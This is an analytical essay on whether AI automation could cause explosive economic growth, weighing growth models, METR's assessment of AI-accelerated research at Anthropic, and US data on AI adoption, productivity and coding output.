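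Barnett and Erdil start with American data for 1988 to 2022, when output per worker grew by about 1.9% a year. Official statistics attribute 0.2 percentage points of that to research by private firms, and Barnett and Erdil estimate that public research contributed about another 0.2. Research therefore accounts for about 0.4 points, or roughly a fifth of the growth. Additional capital accounts for about half, and the rest comes from sources such as better management and learning on the job.

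More than a fifth of growth probably depends on research. Better technology makes more machines worth buying, so some of the growth attributed to capital would not have happened without it. In a standard growth model with a labour share of 0.6, a gain of 0.4 points in productivity growth eventually adds 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67 points, to growth in output per worker. That is about a third of the total, so most growth still comes from other causes.

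How research compares with ordinary work as a use of AI workers depends on how many of them there are. Barnett and Erdil estimate that output responds about five times as strongly to labour as to research, which implies elasticities of about 0.6 and 0.12. They add that the economy spends 20 times as much on labour overall as on research labour. The table uses these figures to compare two ways of employing the same AI workers, assuming that laboratories expand with the research workforce.

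| AI workers, relative to the human workforce | Output if all do ordinary work | Output if all do research |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.03 times | 1.09 times |
| 100% | 1.5 times | 1.4 times |
| 1,000% | 4.2 times | 1.9 times |

A small number of AI workers would do more good in research, where they would double the number of researchers, than spread across the economy, but the opposite is true of a very large number. The figures support Barnett and Erdil's conclusion about where most of the value will eventually come from, but they do not support the idea that ordinary work is the best use of AI at every stage. Companies may still use AI for ordinary work from the start, because most of the benefit of research goes to other firms and the public.

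Barnett and Erdil also expect AI to take over many ordinary jobs before it can do all of a scientist's work. They examined 14 tasks that medical scientists perform, such as preparing tissue samples, handling toxic materials and writing articles, and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six of them, and for only one of the five most important. This is good evidence about medicine but weaker evidence about AI research, which doesn't involve physical tasks like preparing tissue samples.

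They call the result a "general automation explosion". *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D?*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts it with the more common prediction that an intelligence explosion comes first and is followed by an industrial explosion, in which robots and factories rapidly build more robots and factories.

### How growth pays for more computing power

All these AI workers would require heavy investment in computing power. In his interview with Patel, Besiroglu estimated that companies could increase the computing power used for training by another three or four orders of magnitude. By then, data centres, power supplies and chip factories would take up a sizeable share of world output, and further scaling would require a larger economy to pay for it.

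Epoch's *GATE* model represents this dependence as a loop:

1. The economy invests part of its output in chips, chip factories and data centres, and in research on hardware and software.
2. These investments increase effective compute. Better software makes every existing chip more useful, while better hardware benefits only new chips.
3. Effective compute goes either to training, which lets AI do more kinds of task, or to running AI systems, which provides more digital workers for the tasks AI can already do.
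4. Digital workers, people and capital together produce more output, and part of it pays for the next round.

To some extent, running an AI system with more computing power can substitute for training it with more, and vice versa. With one setting of the model, running a system with 100 times as much computing power improves its abilities as much as a training run ten times as large. This substitution works only over a few orders of magnitude. Beyond that, automating a harder task requires training a larger AI model.

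Users set the model's assumptions, including how strongly tasks complement one another, how much progress research produces, how much effective compute full automation requires, and whether displaced workers find other jobs or leave the workforce. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, the model has more than forty parameters. For each set of assumptions, it calculates yearly output growth, consumption, investment, and the share of tasks AI performs.

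The loop slows because computing power gets more expensive when the world tries to expand chip production quickly, chips wear out, and heat limits how much computation the Earth can support. Users can also add an input, such as land, that no investment can increase.

GATE calculates how much an imaginary planner would invest to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. In the basic version, this planner knows exactly how AI will develop. Real investors would probably invest less, because they lack this knowledge and can't collect all the benefits of their research. Optional parts of the model account for both problems.

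The model is better at showing how its parts interact than at predicting a date. It leaves out data shortages and technological progress outside AI. It also doesn't distinguish manual tasks from mental ones, so it can represent a delay in robotics only through a general assumption that some tasks need far more computing power. This is a serious gap in a model of the whole economy, because the price and supply of robots may determine how far automation can spread.

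### Self-improvement as one link in a network

GATE simulates the loop, while Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derive a condition for when such a loop makes growth superexponential. In their model, progress in one research sector makes research in others more productive. Better chips run more AI researchers, who can then improve both software and the next chips. Alongside this technological feedback loop is an economic one, in which higher output pays for more chips and more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

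A simplified version shows how the links add up. Suppose AI does a share *f* of the tasks in every sector, and the supply of AI labour rises by 1%. Suppose also that labour's share of income is 60% and that, in line with the estimates discussed earlier, the returns to research are 5 for chips, 1.25 for AI software and 0.32 for technology in general.

| Where the extra AI labour works | Why this leads to still more AI labour | Further increase |
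|---|---|---|
| Chip research | A dollar buys more computing power | 5*f*% |
| Software research | The same chips run more AI workers | 1.25*f*% |
| Producing goods and services | Higher output pays for more chips | 1*f*% |
| All other research | Better technology raises output, which pays for more chips | 0.53*f*% |
| Total | | about 7.8*f*% |

The last two links include the additional capital that a richer economy builds. The process sustains itself if the initial 1% leads to at least another 1%, which requires *f* to be at least 1/7.8, or about 13%.

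The full model gives the same threshold. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, reports that automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth, and 8% would be enough to double the growth rate. Each further percentage point has a larger effect than the last, because the total effect of an improvement rises steeply as the loop approaches the point where it sustains itself. In their calibration, automating a task in chip research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in ordinary production.

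Suppose the returns to research on AI software are 0.7, so each 1% improvement leads to only another 0.7%. Software research alone then can't sustain an explosion. But if AI also does 5% of the tasks everywhere else, the other links in the network add 0.05 × 6.5%, or about 0.33%. The total is 1.03%, just enough for the process to sustain itself. In this example AI research provides most of the feedback, as Good would expect, but the explosion also depends on chip research and the wider economy, as Besiroglu would insist.

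Davidson and colleagues run a simulation, based on recent trends, that combines full automation of software research with 5% automation elsewhere. In the simulation, output becomes infinite within six years. As with the equations for software, this result is not a forecast of when that would happen.

The thresholds are so low largely because the model assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks, so the tasks that people still do never become a bottleneck. History suggests that this assumption matters a lot. By Jones and Tonetti's rough estimates, machines took over more than two thirds of the tasks people still did between 1950 and 2023, far more than 13%, and growth did not explode. The comparison isn't exact because past machines could rarely do research, but it is a strong reason not to treat 13% as the threshold for explosive growth in the real economy.

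Davidson and colleagues agree that bottlenecks are important, but they show that growth can still become explosive if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough, because each newly automated task partly relieves the bottlenecks. They also note that an economy just above the threshold for explosive growth might take many decades to speed up much. One of them, Korinek, did this research at the University of Virginia and has since moved to the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to a company that sells AI.

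### Could it start with a single city?

Explosive growth might not require the whole economy to automate at once. Patel imagined a second Shenzhen, a city of robot factories in the desert. It would be a small version of the same network, with only the industries that robots need to build more robots.

The city would need many such industries, including mining (unless it had another supply of ore), metalworking, chemicals, electricity, and the production of motors, bearings, sensors and the machine tools to make all of these. Chips would be the hardest part because their supply chain is worldwide. The city could buy chips from outside and pay for them by selling AI services or manufactured goods.

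Buying from outside would work well at first. Suppose the city doubles in size every year and needs 10,000 units of a certain component in its first year. The rest of the world makes a million units that year, and its output grows by 10% a year.

| Years after the start | Size of the city | Units the city needs | Units the world makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 4 | 16 times | 160,000 | 1.5 million |
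| 7 | 128 times | 1.3 million | 1.9 million |
| 8 | 256 times | 2.6 million | 2.1 million |

In the eighth year the city needs more of the component than the world produces. From then on it can grow only as fast as its suppliers, unless it has learned to make the component itself. An almost self-sufficient city could therefore grow more than a hundredfold before outside supply limited its growth. That would alarm its neighbours but might not transform the world economy.

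An industrial explosion that used the existing economy would not require reproducing every supplier, but it would require persuading or paying almost all of them to expand at the same time. A robot maker that can double its output every year gains little if its magnet supplier needs five years to open a mine. Forethought's 90% estimate for a full-stack explosion leaves out this difficulty because it assumes that AI and robots already run the whole supply chain.

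80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests that feedback loops outside algorithms could transform society even without superintelligence, but over 5 to 20 years rather than a few months. Twenty years would be slower than the takeoff Vinge imagined but faster than the spread of electric motors through American factories.

### Growth models far outside their data

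All these calculations apply models of past growth to an economy unlike any in the past. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) critiques Erdil and Besiroglu's paper and Davidson's earlier report, treating their work as a useful thought experiment but a poor basis for forecasts.

One of its objections is that such models are extremely sensitive to the exponent on capital. In the simplest version, growth fades if the exponent is slightly below 1 and accelerates to infinity if it is slightly above. Erdil and Besiroglu answer that progress in ideas lowers the threshold to 0.68, which leaves a wide margin. The Foundation accepts the arithmetic but doubts that research would still contribute the other 0.32 if the number of researchers grew without limit. It expects the returns to research to fall towards zero without a major technological breakthrough.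 Nobody can check this directly, because research effort has never grown that quickly across a whole economy.

The critique also argues that increasing returns in one firm or industry may not produce increasing returns for the whole economy. A pizzeria may get better at making pizza as it grows, but eventually people have had enough pizza and want hamburgers, and new ideas about pizza don't help much in making hamburgers. As an economy grows, it spreads its research over more products. Some newer growth models include this effect, and in them a larger economy does not automatically grow faster.

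This weakens the argument that depends on ideas much more than the argument that depends only on cheap AI workers, which doesn't assume any technological progress. The Foundation for American Innovation disputes the second argument using evidence from migration. People who move from poor countries to the United States immediately close more than 40% of the wage gap with Americans, which suggests that technology and institutions matter more than the number or skill of workers. But AI workers would join economies that already have good technology and institutions, so this evidence counts against explosive growth more in poor countries than in rich ones.

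Finally, the Foundation argues that people have to want what the machines produce. Rich people have only 24 hours in a day to enjoy their purchases, and if the owners of capital spent all their income on more capital, the result could be empty buildings like those in China's ghost cities. Erdil and Besiroglu considered a related objection, that people might insist on human teachers or therapists. They calculated that if 5–10% of tasks were valuable only when people did them, output could still rise by three or four orders of magnitude, assuming an elasticity of 0.7 between those services and everything else. With the elasticity of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for tasks, the same method gives an increase of about 27 to 72 times.

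The Foundation expects an intelligence explosion and a dramatic but temporary acceleration in growth, though it finds it hard to imagine growth of 30% a year lasting long. Erdil and Besiroglu are more confident about growth than about an intelligence explosion, but they warn against high confidence in either direction because their conclusion relies on growth models applied outside the conditions in which economists have tested them. History provides no direct test, because no economy has ever been able to manufacture its own workforce.

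## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI companies use their own systems to build the next ones, so if AI is speeding up AI research, the effect should show up there first. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration was probably due to AI.

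The conclusion covers "well-specified tasks", which a computer program or a language model can grade. METR called the estimate highly uncertain and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. Anthropic's researchers mostly used AI as an assistant, so people still directed the work.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, who held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

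METR also studied data that AI companies normally keep secret. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces METR's list, which includes benchmark scores, the efficiency of training methods over time, headcount, spending on AI agents, and internal documents about research that AI had done by itself. Some of the scores came from unreleased Anthropic models. Three of these, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

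METR's main published measure is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table shows how fast scores have risen since October 2025, relative to the rate before.

| Analysis | Growth relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1–2.9 times |
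| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The main estimate is that Anthropic made about two years of progress in one year. The confidence interval covers only the statistical uncertainty in that estimate. Other reasonable choices in the analysis give results as low as 1.1 years of progress in one year, which would be hardly any acceleration.

METR offers two explanations for why the figure drops from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes other developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look steeper than it was and the 1.9 less reliable. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make their scores a poorer guide to ability and the 1.4 less reliable.

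The result depends heavily on the unreleased models. Anthropic had earlier fitted a straight line to the scores of its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6, and the line rose by about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, or about five months of progress at the old rate, but Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only one point above it. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could see one jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace, but he thinks the scores of the newer internal models rule that out. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published with Haiku 5.5 because of those internal models.

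AECI consists of tasks that are easy to check and therefore easy to train for, so scores may rise faster than ability at vaguer work such as deciding which experiment to run. METR says its estimate may be too high for this reason, and because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. It says the estimate could instead be too low, because some growth rates had recently risen further and AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's practical impact.

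### How much comes from AI?

METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

Suppose progress used to run at 1 unit a year and now runs at 2. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra unit, the pace without it would be 1.2 units, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. The true ratio would be somewhat higher if AI was already helping before October 2025.

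This distinction helps reconcile METR's findings with Anthropic's statements in August. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said in that month's Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not believe the research was twice as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic also said it had become less confident in this judgement because its most concrete tests were too easy to show further improvement. In September it put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to Mowshowitz. A ratio of 1.7 fits all these statements, even if overall progress has doubled.

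Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the cause must plausibly be AI rather than more computing power or other inputs. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

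The two measures are not directly comparable, because METR measured the acceleration against an average that may have been unusually low, while Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. If that rate was 25% above METR's average, a doubling by METR's measure would be only a 1.6-fold increase by Anthropic's. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, called it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed an early warning threshold.

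### Evidence that outsiders can't check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and METR could disclose any removals. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow progress down. Cotra notes that the removed material includes METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI.

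Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended this decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that explaining what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He accepted that the decision makes METR's work harder to check. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research by an amount that is hard to state exactly. He said the company planned to publish its own analysis within weeks.

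Mowshowitz infers that METR has a stronger case than the one it could publish. He may be right, but METR wrote that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. Members of METR's team still disagreed with one another at the end.

The best reason to take the conclusion seriously is that it surprised the METR researchers who reached it. They had expected diminishing returns to prevent a large acceleration unless some other input grew much faster. Most of those who worked on the project came to believe in a doubling after seeing the data.

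But their independence had limits. Bot Mutiny reports that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict checked that person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised the redactions. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors tend to pay more for a company that is progressing quickly.

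### What the public record shows

Earlier evidence of faster progress has a different explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, to four measures of AI capability and tested how well each curve predicted held-out data. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models. These models work through a problem in steps before they answer. People developed this technique, so faster progress is not in itself a sign that AI is improving AI.

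The public Epoch Capabilities Index has shown little further acceleration since then. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and its GPT-6 Astra scored 167 thirteen months later, a rise of about 16 points a year. If the pace had doubled, the rise would have been about 28 points a year.

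Both findings could be right. The public index leaves out unreleased models and follows the best score from any company, whereas METR followed one company over time. If Anthropic had been behind and then caught up, its scores would have risen faster than the best score in the industry. That could explain part of the gap between METR's 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's recent pace would then be a poor guide to the whole field's.

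Combined figures can mislead in the other direction too. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, looks at the combined revenue of leading AI companies other than Google, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 8-fold a year in the first part of 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Growth in the total sped up as Anthropic came to make up more of it, which could happen without either company growing faster than before.

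### What AI agents can do by themselves

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolated from this trend that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. But the trend covers only a few months, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude had led.

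OpenAI announced the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI also relied on its own measurements. Help Net Security reported that people still had to step in on more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed. Naam reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, while the company says it is on course for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

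In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tried to test this independently. They gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, and Anthropic has since trained more capable models. But the outcome suggests that an agent can do a project's technical work and still fail to produce a finding that experts accept.

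METR found a similar limit at Anthropic, where AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Researchers did describe "signs of life", early indications that such contributions might come soon. For now, recursive self-improvement at Anthropic means that people use AI to build better AI.

### Why more code is not more research

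Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic warned that this was "almost certainly an overstatement" of their productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Writing code is also only part of research. Suppose a researcher spends five days of a ten-day project writing code and the other five choosing questions and interpreting results. If AI makes the coding eight times faster, the project takes 5.6 days, and the researcher completes 1.8 times as many projects. If each project needs as much code as before, the researcher also produces only 1.8 times as much code. To produce eight times as much, the researcher has to put eight times as much code into each project, so the coding takes five days again and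 the number of projects does not rise. The extra code might be useful additional experiments or longer programs that do the same job.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated what the eightfold rise would imply if a line of code were still worth as much as it was before 2025. In every model he tried, under standard economic assumptions, it implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output (Kwa, 2026). He stressed that others at METR disagree, and that Claude had checked the mathematics but no second person had.

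How much extra code raises research output depends heavily on the assumptions. Suppose output depends on coding and everything else with an elasticity of substitution of 1. If coding has a weight of one half, eight times as much code raises output by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. If its weight is one quarter, the factor is about 1.7. If half of the new code is worthless, useful code has risen fourfold, and output at equal weights doubles.

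Anthropic's employees report much larger gains. In informal polls on the company's chat system in October, users of its most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That is twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with the Mythos 5 model. As Infobae recounts, METR considered this very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) had criticised a staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. It also cited its own earlier research, which found that people have trouble answering such surveys accurately.

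Even much smaller claims had met with doubt. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thought it very unlikely that AI had made Anthropic's technical staff four times more productive. Its *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, with a gain that large, Anthropic would be equally happy if those staff had no AI but could do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour.

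### What it would take to double the pace

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled overall progress, it must have made researchers far more than twice as fast, because faster researchers directly speed up only software. If software and training compute used to contribute equally, and growth in training compute has not changed, then software progress has to triple for overall progress to double. If software used to contribute twice as much as training compute, software progress has to be 2.5 times as fast.

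Software progress in turn depends on both researchers and experiments. If the two have equal weights and an elasticity of 1, researchers must work nine times as fast to triple the speed of software research without more experiments, since √9 = 3. Cotra allows for two to three times as much software progress, which would require researchers to work four to nine times as fast.

The table uses Davidson's formula, from the dispute over computing power, to extend her calculation. It assumes that training compute and software previously contributed equally, that AI caused all of the acceleration, and that computing power for experiments kept growing at its old rate.

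| Overall progress | Software progress needed | Researcher speed, elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.83 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 4 times | 2.7 times | 2.6 times | 2.3 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 9 times | 3.5 times | 3.2 times | 2.8 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | impossible | 12 times | 9 times | 6 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | impossible | 54 times | 25 times | 12 times |

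METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is therefore compatible with anything from a modest to an enormous speed-up of researchers. If its all-developer figure of 1.4 is closest to the truth, researchers would need to be only about three times as fast, assuming an elasticity of 1.

The table also bears on the argument about chips, because at an elasticity of 0.5, no number of AI researchers could have doubled overall progress. If METR is right about both the doubling and its cause, 0.5 is too low, unless Anthropic had more computing power for experiments or better software reduced the computing power each experiment needed. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but the published parts of the assessment give no figures for the computing power used in experiments.

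Cotra then adjusts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, while the number of human researchers keeps growing at about its old rate. AI therefore has to help more and more just to maintain the faster pace. This brings her estimate of the current speed-up to about 10 times, though she calls this figure very uncertain. She compares the speed-up to a time warp in which every researcher experiences ten days for each day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would not have the same effect, because they would get in one another's way.

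Cotra's estimate is close to the 12 times that employees reported, and she finds the match surprisingly good. But the match is weaker support than it appears, because METR distrusts the survey and her figure could easily be several times higher or lower. If Redwood Research is right that even a fourfold speed-up is unlikely, overall progress may have risen by less than a factor of two, or AI may have caused less of the rise than METR thinks.

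### Acceleration without an explosion

METR's result is evidence that Anthropic's models are improving faster than they used to. A self-sustaining loop would also require each improvement to cause further ones at least as large, without additional staff or chips. For an intelligence explosion, the pace would also have to keep rising quickly through many more doublings.

A year of fast progress can't distinguish between these possibilities. In the hypothetical table below, an index first rises 14 points a year, close to Anthropic's earlier trend, and then speeds up by a factor of 1.9.

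| | Points gained before | First faster year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The acceleration fades | 14 | 27 | 20 | 16 |
| The new pace holds | 14 | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| The pace rises by the same factor every year | 14 | 27 | 51 | 96 |

Only the third row looks like the start of an explosion, but in all three rows, a check after the first faster year would show that the pace had almost doubled.

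A large benefit from AI also does not mean that the loop is strong. The loop's strength depends on how much the next improvement in AI adds to research. A company might give its researchers a tool that makes them twice as fast, then find that a better version hardly makes them any faster. Wu's rough calculation, like Naam's, suggested that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. Neither Wu nor Naam had METR's data from inside Anthropic, which may justify a higher estimate but have not shown that the loop can sustain itself.

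METR sees a significant risk that progress will accelerate further. It found no sign that a shortage of new algorithms, data or computing power would prevent further progress over the next twelve months. But its view of these obstacles changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it said it was not confident in its latest assessment.

Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz writes that one could similarly infer that fully automated self-improvement is less than a year away, but that the estimates may be wrong or progress may hit obstacles. Both extrapolations assume something like the third row of the table. That assumption is plausible if AI soon takes over the parts of research that people still do, but it goes beyond the data, which cover a single year at one company.

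To test it, researchers would need to know whether Anthropic's models keep improving faster after October 2026 while its staff and computing power grow at their old rates. They would also need to measure progress on vaguer tasks, because the models are approaching the top scores on many of the tests in Anthropic's index. An index with too few hard questions could show a slowdown even if the models were improving faster than ever.

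## Has faster AI progress reached the wider economy?

Anthropic may be improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, but US productivity was still growing at an ordinary pace in autumn 2026. About a quarter of firms used AI, and output per hour of work had risen by 2.1% in a year.

Critics who say that growth needs complementary changes in many industries would expect AI to progress faster than the wider economy. But people who expect a software-only explosion think it would start inside AI companies, so slow gains elsewhere are only weak evidence against them. We learn more by finding out which step limits output and how quickly firms can speed it up.

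### How many firms use AI?

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks roughly 200,000 businesses whether they have used AI in the last two weeks. Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that 3.7% said yes in September 2023 and about 10% in late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau expanded the question from the production of goods or services to any business function, and the figure jumped to about 18%, so the numbers before and after the change are not comparable.

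Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17–20% of firms answered yes to the broader question, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). By October the share was 24.6%. The question's wording then changed again, because President Trump had ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". In the next survey, 24.2% of firms said yes, while "do not know" answers rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. Among firms that gave a definite answer, the share using AI rose from 27.2% to 28.1%, so the small drop in yes answers is not good evidence that firms were giving up AI.

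Large firms use AI more than small ones. By October 2026, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used it, compared with 21–24% of firms with fewer than 50, as Willison calculated from the Census data in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). The share of workers employed by firms that use AI is therefore higher than the share of firms that use it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025 and that these firms employed 32% of workers.

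Other sources report much higher AI use. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) says that about 41% of individuals reported using generative AI for work in November 2025. According to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product in September 2026. That figure comes from Ramp, a payments platform whose customers use digital tools more than most firms do. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI.

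In all these figures, a firm where one employee drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as a firm that has rebuilt a department around AI. Most use seems to be light. The executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. If AI doubled what they got done in those hours, it would add less than 4% to the work done in a 40-hour week. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a survey of people who had completed a Goldman Sachs programme for small businesses. Of their businesses, 86% used AI, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their main operations.

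Firms have predicted their own adoption fairly well. At the beginning of 2025, around 9% planned to use AI within six months, and by the end of June adoption matched that figure, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). In the Census surveys up to May 2026, 20–23% expected to use it within six months, slightly fewer than actually did. Kommersant's *ИИ играет по-крупному* (2026) reports that the OECD projects about 45% of firms in its mostly rich member countries will use AI by 2030, up from 20.3% in 2025.

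### Productivity, profits and spending

Output per hour in American business outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Quarterly rates vary a lot, and government statisticians had just revised the second quarter's rate from 1.4% to 2.1%. Over the whole year, productivity rose by 2.1%, a figure that also appears in the title of the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

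Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. But the faster growth began three years before ChatGPT launched, and growth in the latest year was no faster than the average since 2019. AI may have made up for weaker growth from other causes, but the national figures show no acceleration as more firms adopted it.

Employment shows little effect either. Between November 2025 and February 2026, 95.7% of firms told the Census Bureau that AI had not changed their number of employees over the previous six months. The rest reported increases and decreases in almost equal numbers, as Tabarrok notes.

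The consulting company McKinsey found a similar gap between use and results when it surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of large organisations scaling up AI agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year. Among organisations with revenue below $1 billion, it stayed at 22%. Eight in ten respondents said AI made them personally more productive, but only 37% said it had added anything to their organisation's profit before interest and tax, about the same as the year before.

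Gains could be growing even though the 37% is unchanged, because an organisation that earns ten times as much from AI as last year still counts only once. However, the share that attributed at least 5% of profit to AI and called its impact significant also stayed flat, at about 6%. These organisations had redesigned their work around AI, much as the most productive factories of the 1920s had rearranged their machines around electric motors. The survey can't show whether the redesign caused the profits, and McKinsey sells advice on such redesigns.

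AI companies' revenue depends on a small number of heavy users. According to Inc. Russia, about 1% of Ramp's more than 85,000 client companies provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from Ramp's clients. The median company in that top 1% spends about $10,200 per employee each month on AI, compared with $16.32 for the median Ramp client. Engineering departments accounted for 72% of the spending whose purpose Ramp could identify.

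Total AI spending by these companies rose by 1.65% between September and October 2026, a pace of about 22% a year. But the average price of processing the same amount of text fell by 21% that month, which implies that the companies used AI to process roughly 29% more text. Revenue can therefore grow much more slowly than use, particularly if customers switch to cheaper models.

Investment in data centres is a poor test of whether AI helps the rest of the economy, because building a data centre adds to national output straight away, even if nobody ever makes productive use of it. For the investment to pay off, either many more companies must become heavy users of AI or the existing heavy users must spend far more.

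### More code but few extra releases

Software is the best place to look for the cause of the gap, because programmers adopted AI early and their work leaves detailed records. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, from 2022 to 2026 and compared three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that write code alongside a developer, and agents that work on a task alone.

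They matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Comparing adopters with non-adopters from the same period would have been less reliable, because many non-adopters may have been using other AI tools privately. They also applied the method to coding tools without AI to check that it did not produce false effects. The table shows the combined effect of all three generations at each stage of production.

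| Stage | Output relative to before adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

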